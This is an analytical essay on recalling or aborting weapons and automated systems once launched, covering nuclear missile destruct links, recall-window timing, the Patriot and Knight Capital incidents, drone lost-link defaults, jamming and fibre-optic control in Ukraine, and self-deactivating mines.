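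The objection is strong because an enemy with the codes could destroy every missile at once. If a random fault ruins one missile in a hundred, a force of 400 loses about four. If there is instead a one-in-a-hundred chance that an enemy holds every code, the average loss is still four missiles, but there is a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 400. The missiles are there to convince an enemy that an attack would be suicidal, and an enemy who thought it had the codes might stop believing that. An enemy gains little by destroying a test missile, so a test range can use a system that destroys the missile when in doubt.

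Stolen codes would still be an unreliable basis for starting a nuclear war. The thief could not test them without revealing the theft, and would have to trust that nobody had changed them since. The codes would also be useless against weapons without destruct circuits. According to Allen and Levin, about half of the active US arsenal is on submarines, so if only the land-based missiles had the circuits, there would be a very large force that the thief could not stop.

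Nuclear forces have faced a similar danger before launch. Drawing on interviews with former Soviet missile officers, Blair (1992), in *Break-Up of the U.S.S.R*, describes electronic systems that let senior Soviet commanders quickly disable launchers and lower-level command posts. An enemy who got into those systems might have disabled part of the force, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought tight control was worth the risk. The comparison is imperfect because a launcher on the ground can take its orders over guarded cables, while a missile in space needs a radio receiver that anyone may try to reach.

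The Air Force and the Navy were still making Power's argument in 1990, when Senator Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, called on the Pentagon to develop ways of destroying or recalling missiles in flight. The Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990) reports Nunn's reply that if the country was trying to put a dome over the world with "Star Wars", its space-based missile defence programme, it could surely work out a secure link to its own missiles. The comparison is fair on ambition and money, but a compromised destruct link could disable a country's whole deterrent, a worse failure than a missile defence that lets some warheads through. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who welcomed Nunn's wider review of nuclear safeguards, was unsure that it was time even to explore whether engineers could build a secure link.

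Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the extra complexity and the possible loss of reliability. A circuit that can destroy a missile may do so by accident, and Frankel did not estimate how often. At a rate of one in a thousand, a force of 400 missiles would lose less than half a missile on average, so the commanders' worry seems much less serious than Power's. If they had to choose, the commanders leaned toward in-flight destruction over locks, because it would not stop a captain from firing. The campaign group Don't Bank on the Bomb worries that launch crews who believe a launch can be undone may grow careless.

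### Thirty-five years of proposals

Nunn had adopted the idea fairly recently. In 1988 he favoured interceptors to shoot down stray missiles. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *‘In Too Deep’ on Weapons*, replied that fitting destruct devices to all nuclear delivery vehicles, by mutual agreement, would be simpler and would cover more than ballistic missiles. Nunn's call in 1990 led to an official review, set up by Defense Secretary Dick Cheney and led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. Its final report came out in 1992, and large parts are still secret.

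The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation that Nunn later co-founded, collected the public information in its *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). One study group examined post-launch destruct devices for every kind of US nuclear weapon, eventually including bombs, and arrived at five options, called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The summary does not explain the names. "Active destruct" sounds like Frankel's scheme, in which a missile that receives no signal keeps flying. "Active enable" may mean a weapon that needs a further signal before it can explode. Such a weapon would be safer after an accident, but an enemy could neutralise it by jamming the signal, without stealing a code.

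The committee's recommendations on these devices are not public. The committee also considered coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, the safeguard that Frankel's retired commanders had liked least. The Pentagon finished adding these locks to its ballistic missile submarines in 1996 or 1997.

Nunn took up the proposal again in 2001, after leaving the Senate. According to Aviation Week's *Cheap Missile Defense*, he called destruct packages on American and Russian missiles the shortest and cheapest route to missile defence. They would protect each country only against the other side's mistakes, and only if the other side fitted them. Frankel had also noticed that each country gains most from the equipment on its rival's missiles. He hoped that this would make cooperation attractive, and suggested that the superpowers share relay satellites, with each country's secret circuitry in a separate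 package.

A 2003 RAND study by David Mosher and Lowell Schwartz compared ten ways of reducing the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, including destruct-after-launch. (According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow* (2003), a notice of a seminar on the study, NTI funded it, so this was not wholly independent support.) Under the plan in Mosher's briefing, consultations on destruct-after-launch would come first, and a midcourse system would follow within five to seven years. The measures for the first year were simpler and included moving US submarines away from Russia and making a third of the silo-based missiles slower to launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) later urged the United States to remove rapid-launch options from its plans. Such measures make a hasty launch less likely and give an enemy no code to steal, but they cannot stop a missile already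 in flight.

RAND's timetable would have put a system in place by about 2010, but none appeared. The next push came from NTI. In a paper for the organisation, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Use by Increasing Leadership Decision Time*, Andreasen urged the Biden administration to hold a new fail-safe review that would examine post-launch destruct devices. Congress ordered a review in its defence act for 2022. The act required the Pentagon to conduct it "in a manner similar to" the 1992 review (quoted in Andreasen 2024, *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe*). That wording would have allowed the reviewers to look at in-flight destruction again, but did not require them to.

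The review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing, according to NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World*. NTI campaigned for the review and follows it closely, but reports no findings. Whether the reviewers considered destruct devices, and what they concluded about them, is not public.

In September 2024 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, proposed that the Pentagon build an abort link into Sentinel, the programme to replace the Minuteman III at an estimated cost of $140 billion. The link would run one way, from the president to the missile, and controllers would load its codes just before launch. It could work through the five minutes of powered flight and the 20 to 25 minutes of coasting. On re-entry, hot, electrically charged gas blocks radio for most of the last minute, leaving at best a few seconds to receive a command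 before detonation. Satellite navigation signals carry about 50 bits a second, which Allen and Levin consider more than enough. At that rate, one of Frankel's 32-bit codes would take less than a second to send.

Allen and Levin argue that officials have underestimated how well engineers can now protect a command link. Modern receivers can pick out very weak signals and reject interference, and modern chips have layers of protection that did not exist a decade ago. These are a good defense against an enemy who listens in or transmits false commands, but a weaker one against people with inside knowledge, who were Power's worry. Loading the codes at the last moment leaves a spy less time to copy them, but somebody still has to generate them and keep them ready for the president. Allen and Levin also acknowledge that their scheme depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's electronics.

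Depending on where the missile is, the proposed abort command would blow up the rocket, send it off into space or disarm the warhead. The target country could easily see only the first two, and both work only while the rocket is still climbing. For most of the flight, the command would disarm the warhead but leave it on course, and the proposal does not explain how the target country would know that the warhead was harmless.

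More recent appeals have focused on reviews. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, a collection of documents from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), includes a February 2026 statement in which 75 senior figures urged every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for new reviews in all those countries, this time accounting for the AI that their armed forces are building into nuclear systems.

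## Is there enough time to recall a system once something is wrong?

An abort link on a nuclear missile would be useless if the president took 31 minutes to order the abort. Any recall has to finish before the point of no return, which gives a simple condition:

t_notice + t_decide + t_send + t_effect < W

W is the recall window, which starts at the first sign that something is wrong. The first term is the time somebody takes to recognise that sign, and the second is the time somebody with authority takes to order a stop. The third is the time the order takes to reach the system and pass its checks, and the fourth is the time the system takes to carry it out.

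Signal travel is usually the smallest part of the time a recall takes. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal going up and back covers at least 72,000 kilometres, which takes about a quarter of a second at the speed of light. Sending a whole message can take longer. The cautious schedule that Frankel proposed needed ten minutes.

People usually take longer to react than the signal takes to arrive. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that even someone paying perfect attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it. That is twice the satellite delay, and it assumes the problem is obvious. A range safety officer, who has the destruct limits drawn on the screen, takes three to five seconds. Someone who first has to work out whether the display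 is correct can take minutes.

### Thirty minutes, an hour and ten seconds

An intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) estimates that modern sensors would first detect a solid-fuel missile about 30 seconds after launch, and models the missile as burning for 170 seconds. That leaves about 140 seconds to decide on an abort and carry it out while the engines are running. These figures are for detecting a North Korean missile, and a country with sensors at its own silos would know sooner. This might be enough time to abort an obviously accidental launch, but it is very little time to find out whether somebody in the chain of command gave a valid order.

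If the abort also works while the warhead is coasting, the deadline moves to the radio blackout on re-entry, about 29 minutes after launch. That could leave enough time to abort even a launch made on a false alarm. Suppose a warning system reports an attack that would land at minute 30, and the president fires silo-based missiles at minute 12. They would lose radio contact at about minute 41 and land at minute 42. Even if nobody found the fault in the warning system, leaders would learn at minute 30 that the alarm was false, because nothing would explode. They would then have about 11 minutes to send the abort command, and Frankel's transmission schedule would take ten of them.

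Allen and Levin give submarine-launched missiles about half the flight time of land-based ones, so in the same example they would land at about minute 27, three minutes before the alarm proved false and too late to recall them.

A cruise missile gives people much more time. Cummings mentions Tomahawks striking from over 1,000 miles away, a flight of about 107 minutes at 15 kilometres a minute. If planners discovered half an hour after launch that they had picked the wrong building, they would have more than an hour to get a decision and divert the missile, but the two-hour wait for a decision that Strategic Air Command complained about in 1957 would still be too long. If a surveillance aircraft saw a bus pull up beside the target three minutes before impact, they would have only those three minutes to recall the missile, however long it had been flying.

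A long flight doesn't help if nobody knows anything is wrong. In May 1999 a US aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. Cummings traces the mistake partly to faulty maps and a review that missed the error. A cruise missile with the same coordinates could have flown for an hour and three-quarters without anyone knowing of a reason to stop it.

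In the last ten seconds of a small drone's attack, every delay matters. Suppose the operator is watching the drone's video through a satellite and a child walks into view. The picture arrives a quarter of a second late, the operator takes four seconds to understand it and call off the attack, the order takes another quarter of a second to arrive, and the drone needs two seconds to pull clear. The recall therefore takes 6.5 seconds. It works with 3.5 seconds to spare if the child appears ten seconds before impact, but fails if the child appears six seconds before, even though the link, the drone and the operator have all worked normally. At a diving speed of 45 metres a second, the drone covers about 290 metres in 6.5 seconds, so a recall fails if the child appears when the drone is closer than that.

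### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer had very broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the Tornado's descent toward its base matched them. The battery sent a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's transponder was faulty and did not reply. The Patriot crew's radar screen therefore showed a missile coming straight at them.

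The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Holding fire would have been enough, so they needed no special abort command. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. They also had little to check the screen against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

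The American investigation found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. This weakens the case for relying on recall more than a finding of negligence would have, because a more diligent crew might also have fired.

In April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Extra supervisors are a weak safeguard if they are all likely to make the same mistake.

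The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operating procedure as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles over 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five of these 11 engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

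More control over a system does not guarantee that it will be stopped faster. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, quotes a clear warning that came over a voice circuit: "Stop shooting at us." The investigation found that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes after it was first reported. Investigators also found, according to Task & Purpose, that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent and that people at several levels could have prevented it.

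### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software that trades shares can do its damage faster than most weapons, but it may also give earlier warning. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, sets out how the broker lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. (Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.)

A technician had installed new code on only seven of the eight servers in Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders and sends them to the market. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on that function, so the day's orders activated it. The function no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders to the market. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes from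 212 customer orders.

From 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the disabled function. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had a recall window of 89 minutes in which stopping the router would have prevented the whole loss. Nobody acted on the e-mails, which Knight had not designed as alerts and which staff generally did not read when they came in.

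When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, fell behind when trading was heavy and gave no automatic alarm. Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, the staff tried to repair the router when they should have stopped it.

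Unlike a missile, the router had no single point after which a recall was useless, because each trade became final separately. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so disconnecting the router after five minutes might have prevented most of it.

### Control before launch instead of after

Cummings doubts that a late veto counts as meaningful human control. Some weapons already send pictures until they hit, so a pilot has a short time to change the aim or steer away. But Cummings argues that these pilots are under stress, have too much information and too little time, and fall back on biases that keep them from weighing all the information. Moving the operator to a drone control room removes the physical danger but not the other problems.

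Her example of how badly people can perform is from 1994, when American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. No autonomous weapon was involved. One government investigation found that 130 human errors contributed to the accident.

Cummings would concentrate on certification before launch. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. The makers and the military would prove through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. She thinks the Tomahawk meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped targets. Weapons that use machine learning to find moving targets did not meet it in 2019, because computer vision failed on unfamiliar scenes and engineers could not predict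 when. Image recognition has improved since then, but a weapon would still have to be shown to work in conditions its testers had not thought of. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, contends that systems still degrade unpredictably and without warning outside the conditions they were trained on. The group also agrees with Cummings that short decision times turn human supervision into rubber-stamping.

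The case for certification is strongest in the last few seconds before impact. Cummings imagines a future weapon that detects a child just before impact and diverts itself. She considers such a diversion impossible under present forms of human control. This is slightly too strong, because a Switchblade operator can wave off an attack during the dive, but it is right for anything that happens in the final 6.5 seconds of the example above.

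Cummings's argument is much weaker for a missile with an hour left to fly. Certification cannot account for a later ceasefire, and it would not have prevented the strike on the embassy in Belgrade, because officials had approved the wrong target. She concedes that people make such mistakes at the first level, but replies that responsibility for them is at least clear. Clear responsibility helps an inquiry afterward, but a recall could save the people in the building if someone found the error in time.

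### One person and many machines

The sums so far give each machine its own supervisor. If one person watches several, noticing takes longer, because the operator may be looking at another machine when something goes wrong. In the worst case, the fault appears just after the operator has looked away, and the operator checks all the others before coming back. The largest number of machines that one person can supervise is then

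N = (W − R) / c + 1,

where R is the time needed to recall a machine once the operator looks at it again, and c is the time spent checking each of the others. Robotics researchers call this number the "fan-out" and often estimate it in much the same way, from how long a machine can manage alone and how much attention it then needs.

For the diving drone, W is 10 seconds and R is 6.5 seconds. If each check takes four seconds, N is 1.9, so the operator can safely supervise only one drone. For cruise missiles with an hour left, 15 minutes needed to arrange a recall and five minutes per check, N is ten. The same operator could therefore be an effective safeguard for ten cruise missiles but not for two diving drones.

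This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the operator recognises every fault immediately and that the machines fail one at a time. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that AI makes both problems worse. Displays that explain the AI's reasoning may help, but they also give the operator more to take in, which can weaken control.

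Machines with the same software may also fail together. Gizmodo quotes Paul Scharre, a researcher on autonomous weapons, warning that a fault shared by every weapon of one type could make large numbers fail at once. An operator who checks the weapons one by one will be too late to stop most of the faulty ones. A single command to stop them all would be quicker, but the operator would have to be willing to stop the working ones too.

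### Buying more time

Designers can lengthen the recall window instead of asking people to react faster. If the drone circled for 30 seconds after choosing a target and showed the operator its choice, the operator would have 40 seconds to catch a bad choice instead of 10, and by the same formula one person could supervise nine drones. At half the dive speed, the drone would cover only about 146 metres in the 6.5 seconds that a recall takes, so the final stretch in which recall is too late would be half as long. Neither change would save a child who appeared six seconds before impact, because the recall would still take 6.5 seconds.

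The extra time uses fuel, gives the enemy longer to shoot the drone down and lets a moving target escape. An attacker can often accept those drawbacks, but a defender may not be able to, because the incoming weapon's flight time limits how long it can wait. The American Physical Society calculated how a pause would affect a defence that tries to hit North Korean missiles while their engines are burning. For one solid-fuel type, 30 seconds of decision time would cut the reach of a fast interceptor by about 135 kilometres, and no safe base would then be close enough to protect the US West Coast.

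In finance, a machine can trigger the stop, as autonomous termination systems do on rockets. The account in which Knight's unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm built up about $6.65 billion in positions over the 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic cut-off set at the limit would have triggered in under a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of another group's trading strategies.

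Regulators have installed circuit breakers that halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have nothing similar (Foreign Policy, 2018). An exchange can stop trading for everyone at once, whereas an army that slows down its own weapons cannot be sure the enemy will do the same.

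## What should a system do when the recall signal cannot reach it?

An operator with an hour to stop a missile still cannot stop it if the order never arrives. A remotely supervised system that no longer receives signals from its operators has a lost link, and it then follows a default behavior. Designers have to choose that default before launch, when they know least about what will go wrong.

### How a link fails

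Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block most of the radio signals that carry commands and video. Over flat ground, an operator whose antenna stands two metres high can reach a drone at 100 metres out to about 47 kilometres. If the drone descends to 10 metres, the range falls to about 19 kilometres. (The range in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), with both heights in metres.) An attack drone can therefore lose its link by diving. Transmitters and ground stations also break down, and crews sometimes switch theirs off so that an enemy cannot locate them.

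Jamming drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one. Radio power falls with the square of the distance, so if a jammer is one kilometre from the drone and an operator with an equally powerful transmitter is ten kilometres away, the jammer's signal arrives 100 times as strong. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can make up much of that difference. But jammers are usually near whatever they protect, so the link tends to be worst close to the target, where the operator is most likely to see a reason to call off the attack.

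Friendly forces can also cut the link by accident. On 24 September 2020, an American MQ-9A drone had just landed in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second one on the same frequency. The first lost its link while rolling, turned left and ran off the runway with catastrophic damage, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021). Its lost-link procedure took effect on the ground, so designers have to consider losing the link on a runway as well as in the air.

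A link can also fail in only one direction. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009) describes a Predator drone that in May 2009 lost its return link, which carries data from the aircraft to the ground. The drone never came back to base, and nobody found a crash site. Without a return link, operators may still be able to send an order, but they cannot see whether it is needed or whether it worked. Another Predator disappeared in 2017 after a lost link, and Air Force investigators could not determine why the crew had failed to restore contact.

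### Blocking an order and forging one

An enemy with a strong enough transmitter can block a recall without knowing any secrets, even if the signal is encrypted. The effect lasts only while the jammer is on, and the jammer's signal gives away its position. Forging a recall is harder because the enemy has to guess, steal or copy something that proves the order genuine, and encryption helps protect against this. But a single forged order can be enough if the system cannot undo what it does next.

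Making a recall order harder to forge also makes it easier to block. Suppose the order carries a 32-bit code, the length Frankel proposed for nuclear missiles, and interference flips one bit in a hundred. The code arrives intact with a probability of 0.99³², or about 72%, so a receiver that requires a perfect match rejects more than a quarter of genuine orders. If it allows up to two wrong bits, it accepts 99.6% of them. But it then also accepts 529 different codes instead of one, which raises an enemy's chance of forging the order in 100 guesses from about 1 in 43 million to about 1 in 81,000.

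Repeating the order is a better remedy against random noise. With three copies, a strict receiver has a 98% chance of getting at least one clean one, and forgery becomes no easier. Sending them takes three times as long, however, and a diving drone may not have that time. Repetition also doesn't help against a jammer that drowns out every copy.

Designers could also require less proof that a "stop" order is genuine than they require for an "attack" order. This seems sensible for a single drone, since a forged stop order wastes one drone, while rejecting a genuine one may kill bystanders. It is much harder to defend when a weapon's owner fears, as Strategic Air Command did, that one forged order could stop the entire force.

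Enemies can also forge the signals a drone uses to find its position. In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth drone. An Iranian engineer said the Iranians had cut its command link and then fed it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran while trying to return home. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whichever account is right, a drone that returns home when it loses contact can land in the wrong place if its position data is false.

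### Five defaults on silence

Some aircraft combine several of these defaults, for example by circling for a few minutes and then heading for base.

| Default on silence | What it protects | What it costs | What an enemy can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission, even under heavy jamming | Any chance to correct a mistake once the link fails | Draw the weapon toward a decoy or a crowd, then jam the order to break off |
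| Wait | The choice between attacking and stopping, while fuel lasts | Fuel, time and exposure to enemy fire | Jam until the fuel runs out, or shoot at a circling aircraft |
| Return | The aircraft, and people near the target | The mission; it also needs working navigation and a safe route | Turn attacks back by jamming, lead the aircraft astray with false positions, or follow it to its base |
| Disarm | People near the target, from the warhead | The weapon, which still falls somewhere | Turn weapons into duds by jamming, then collect them |
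| Destroy itself | People farther along the flight path, and any secrets on board | The weapon; debris falls on whoever is below | Destroy every weapon within range of a jammer |

Jamming the recall signal defeats a weapon designed to stop when it loses contact, and prevents the recall of one designed to continue. A drone can circle while it waits for the signal to return, but it still needs a default for when its fuel runs low.

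Suppose an army launches 100 weapons, one of them at a wrong target, and jamming cuts off half of them at random. If the weapons abort when they lose contact, the army gives up 49.5 good attacks on average and prevents half of a mistaken one, a ratio of 99 to 1. Heavier jamming raises both numbers but doesn't change the ratio, which depends only on how often the army picks a wrong target. An army that believes it seldom makes mistakes will therefore expect the rule to stop many good attacks for each mistaken one it prevents, whether or not the belief is true. An enemy who learns of the rule also has a reason to jam more weapons.

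For the nuclear bombers of 1958, one mistaken attack could have started a world war, so it made sense to turn back every crew that heard nothing, even if that cancelled many intended attacks for each mistaken one it prevented. A mistaken attack by a small drone aimed at a truck would do far less harm. Different weapons therefore need different defaults, and the right default for a given weapon may change during its flight. A drone can reasonably continue without a signal for longer over open fields than over a town.

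### The Reaper and the Fire Scout

A system's default response to a lost signal also has to work. On 13 September 2009, the crew of an armed MQ-9 Reaper lost "positive control" during a combat mission over Afghanistan. Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains this term as the ability to connect to the aircraft and steer it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*, the drone stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace, so a crewed aircraft "took proactive measures" to bring it down in a remote area. The drone hit a mountainside, and there were no reports of civilian injuries.

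A year later, the New York Times published more details, drawing on leaked Pentagon documents. According to that account, as summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9*, the Reaper was heading for Tajikistan and repeated attempts to regain control had failed. An F-15E fired a Sidewinder missile that knocked out the drone's engine. The controller then regained the link at the last minute and steered the drone into the mountain.

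The fighter was a way to stop the drone without a link or a working receiver. It depended on a slow target, airspace where American fighters could fly freely, and enough time to get one there. None of these conditions would hold for a missile an hour into enemy territory.

The second case involved no enemy. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter weighing over a tonne, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the controllers lost contact. The aircraft was supposed to return to base by default, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it flew about 32 kilometres northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying that the automatic return "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart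 from its programmed procedures.

The operator regained control by switching to another ground station. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that contact was lost for about 20 minutes and that the aircraft was about 40 miles from the capital. In the meantime, the Navy told the FAA whose aircraft it was, which probably did as much as anything to prevent harm.

The Navy pointed out that its Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours. That total is weak evidence about the default behavior, which matters only when a link fails. If an aircraft lost its link twice in 1,000 hours and failed to return once, the failure rate would be 50%. The useful measure is the share of lost links after which the aircraft did the right thing, and testers can measure it by cutting the link on purpose.

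### Cable and onboard guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these choices on a large scale. Most of the drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian production at 4.5 million a year by 2025. Both armies jam the radio links, and drone makers have responded with onboard guidance and fibre-optic cable.

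With onboard terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone close to the target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the image and steers the last stretch, so jamming the link no longer protects the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from a Washington think tank, says that onboard navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the average number of drones needed per hit falls from nearly seven to 1.3, which roughly fits the think tank's own count of a fall from eight or nine drones per target to one or two. Its figures draw on interviews with officials and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in a high number, but even half the gain would be very large.

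Better software also makes the drone harder to call back. CSIS reports that the distance at which the drone can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, one kilometre in 36 and two kilometres in 72. If jamming cuts the link at the moment of lock-on, the pilot now loses the ability to recall the drone for more than half a minute before impact, up from 11 seconds. If a child walks up to the vehicle in that time, the pilot can't see the child through the drone's camera or stop the strike.

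AI-enhanced drones were rare in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them that year, equal to about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built. Humans still decided whether to attack, and operators could override the automatic functions as long as the link worked. By June 2026, according to Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, pilots still flew the drones by hand while neural networks steered the last part of the flight. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) that drones with some autonomy can complete their task after Russian jamming has cut off the operator, which means that they continue by default when they lose the signal.

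A Ukrainian National Guard programmer in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this "task-level autonomy" because a person still picks the target. Some Russian weapons have gone further. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator.

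Of the two responses to jamming, only fibre-optic control keeps recall. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The pilot can break off the attack as long as the cable holds and the drone has room to turn. Recall is also possible for weapons that lie in wait. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian "sleeper drones" on fibre-optic cable that sit beside supply roads until a target approaches. A crew with an intact cable could leave the drone on the ground when an ambulance passed.

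It is hard to tell how widely each side uses cable. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a Ukrainian officer puts fibre-optic drones at no more than 15% of all drones along the front. The former defence minister counted 352,000 fibre-optic drones delivered since July 2025. That is 16% of the 2.25 million drones that would be produced in half a year at the Australian estimate, which is close to the officer's figure. The share varies greatly between units. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that Ukraine's National Guard used cable for 70% of its drones by September 2026, up from about a fifth.

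Cable can fail too. Crews told Ukrainska Pravda that some spools were badly wound and some fibre did not unwind properly in flight. A spool also adds more than a kilogram to the drone. Typical ranges were 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, although some crews were working at longer distances. A drone whose cable snaps, like one whose radio is jammed, needs a default action for when it receives no signal.

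How long armies keep using cable-controlled drones may depend on price. A 50-kilometre spool used to cost around $300 and now costs about $2,500, the Kyiv Independent reports, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. Cable is impractical for weapons that fly hundreds of kilometres. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes how Russia's long-range Geran drones have begun to compare the ground below with stored map images, which makes jamming satellite navigation less useful. This keeps a drone on course but does not let an operator recall it.

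### Weapons that switch themselves off

A weapon can also self-deactivate, becoming harmless after a set time or event. Jammers cannot block this because it needs no signal. Governments agreed on rules for self-deactivation before they had any radio-controlled weapons.

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, as published by the State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed their target. In present-day terms, the first rule is a default for lost contact, with a delay of up to an hour. In a current of one metre a second, a mine could drift 3.6 kilometres in that hour, so a ship farther away than that would be safe from it even if nobody could find the mine or send it a signal.

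The rules were weaker than they sound. For anchored mines that stay in place, governments promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. Countries that lacked suitable mines could keep using the old ones while they converted them "as soon as possible". The convention applied only if every country fighting in the war had joined it, so it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, according to a legal history of the convention. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, as that history is titled, concludes that the convention still influenced the customary law on sea mines. The convention's mine rules also cover only mines that explode on contact, and most modern mines react to a ship's magnetism or noise.

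*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may remain undestroyed after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently and the first only just meets its limit, the backup may fail in no more than one case in 100.

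The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part essential to the mine, such as a battery. This is a good design because a mine that needs electricity to explode becomes inert when its battery dies, even if everything else in it is broken. A self-destruct charge, by contrast, has to fire at the right moment and may fail. The explosive remains in a deactivated mine, however, and the protocol still obliges the parties to clear their mines after the fighting.

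The limit of one in 1,000 matches the failure rate that US test ranges allow for flight termination equipment. But ranges expect that equipment to act within a quarter of a second, while the mine has 120 days. A mine that will destroy itself on the thirtieth day can still injure or kill a farmer who steps on it on the third.

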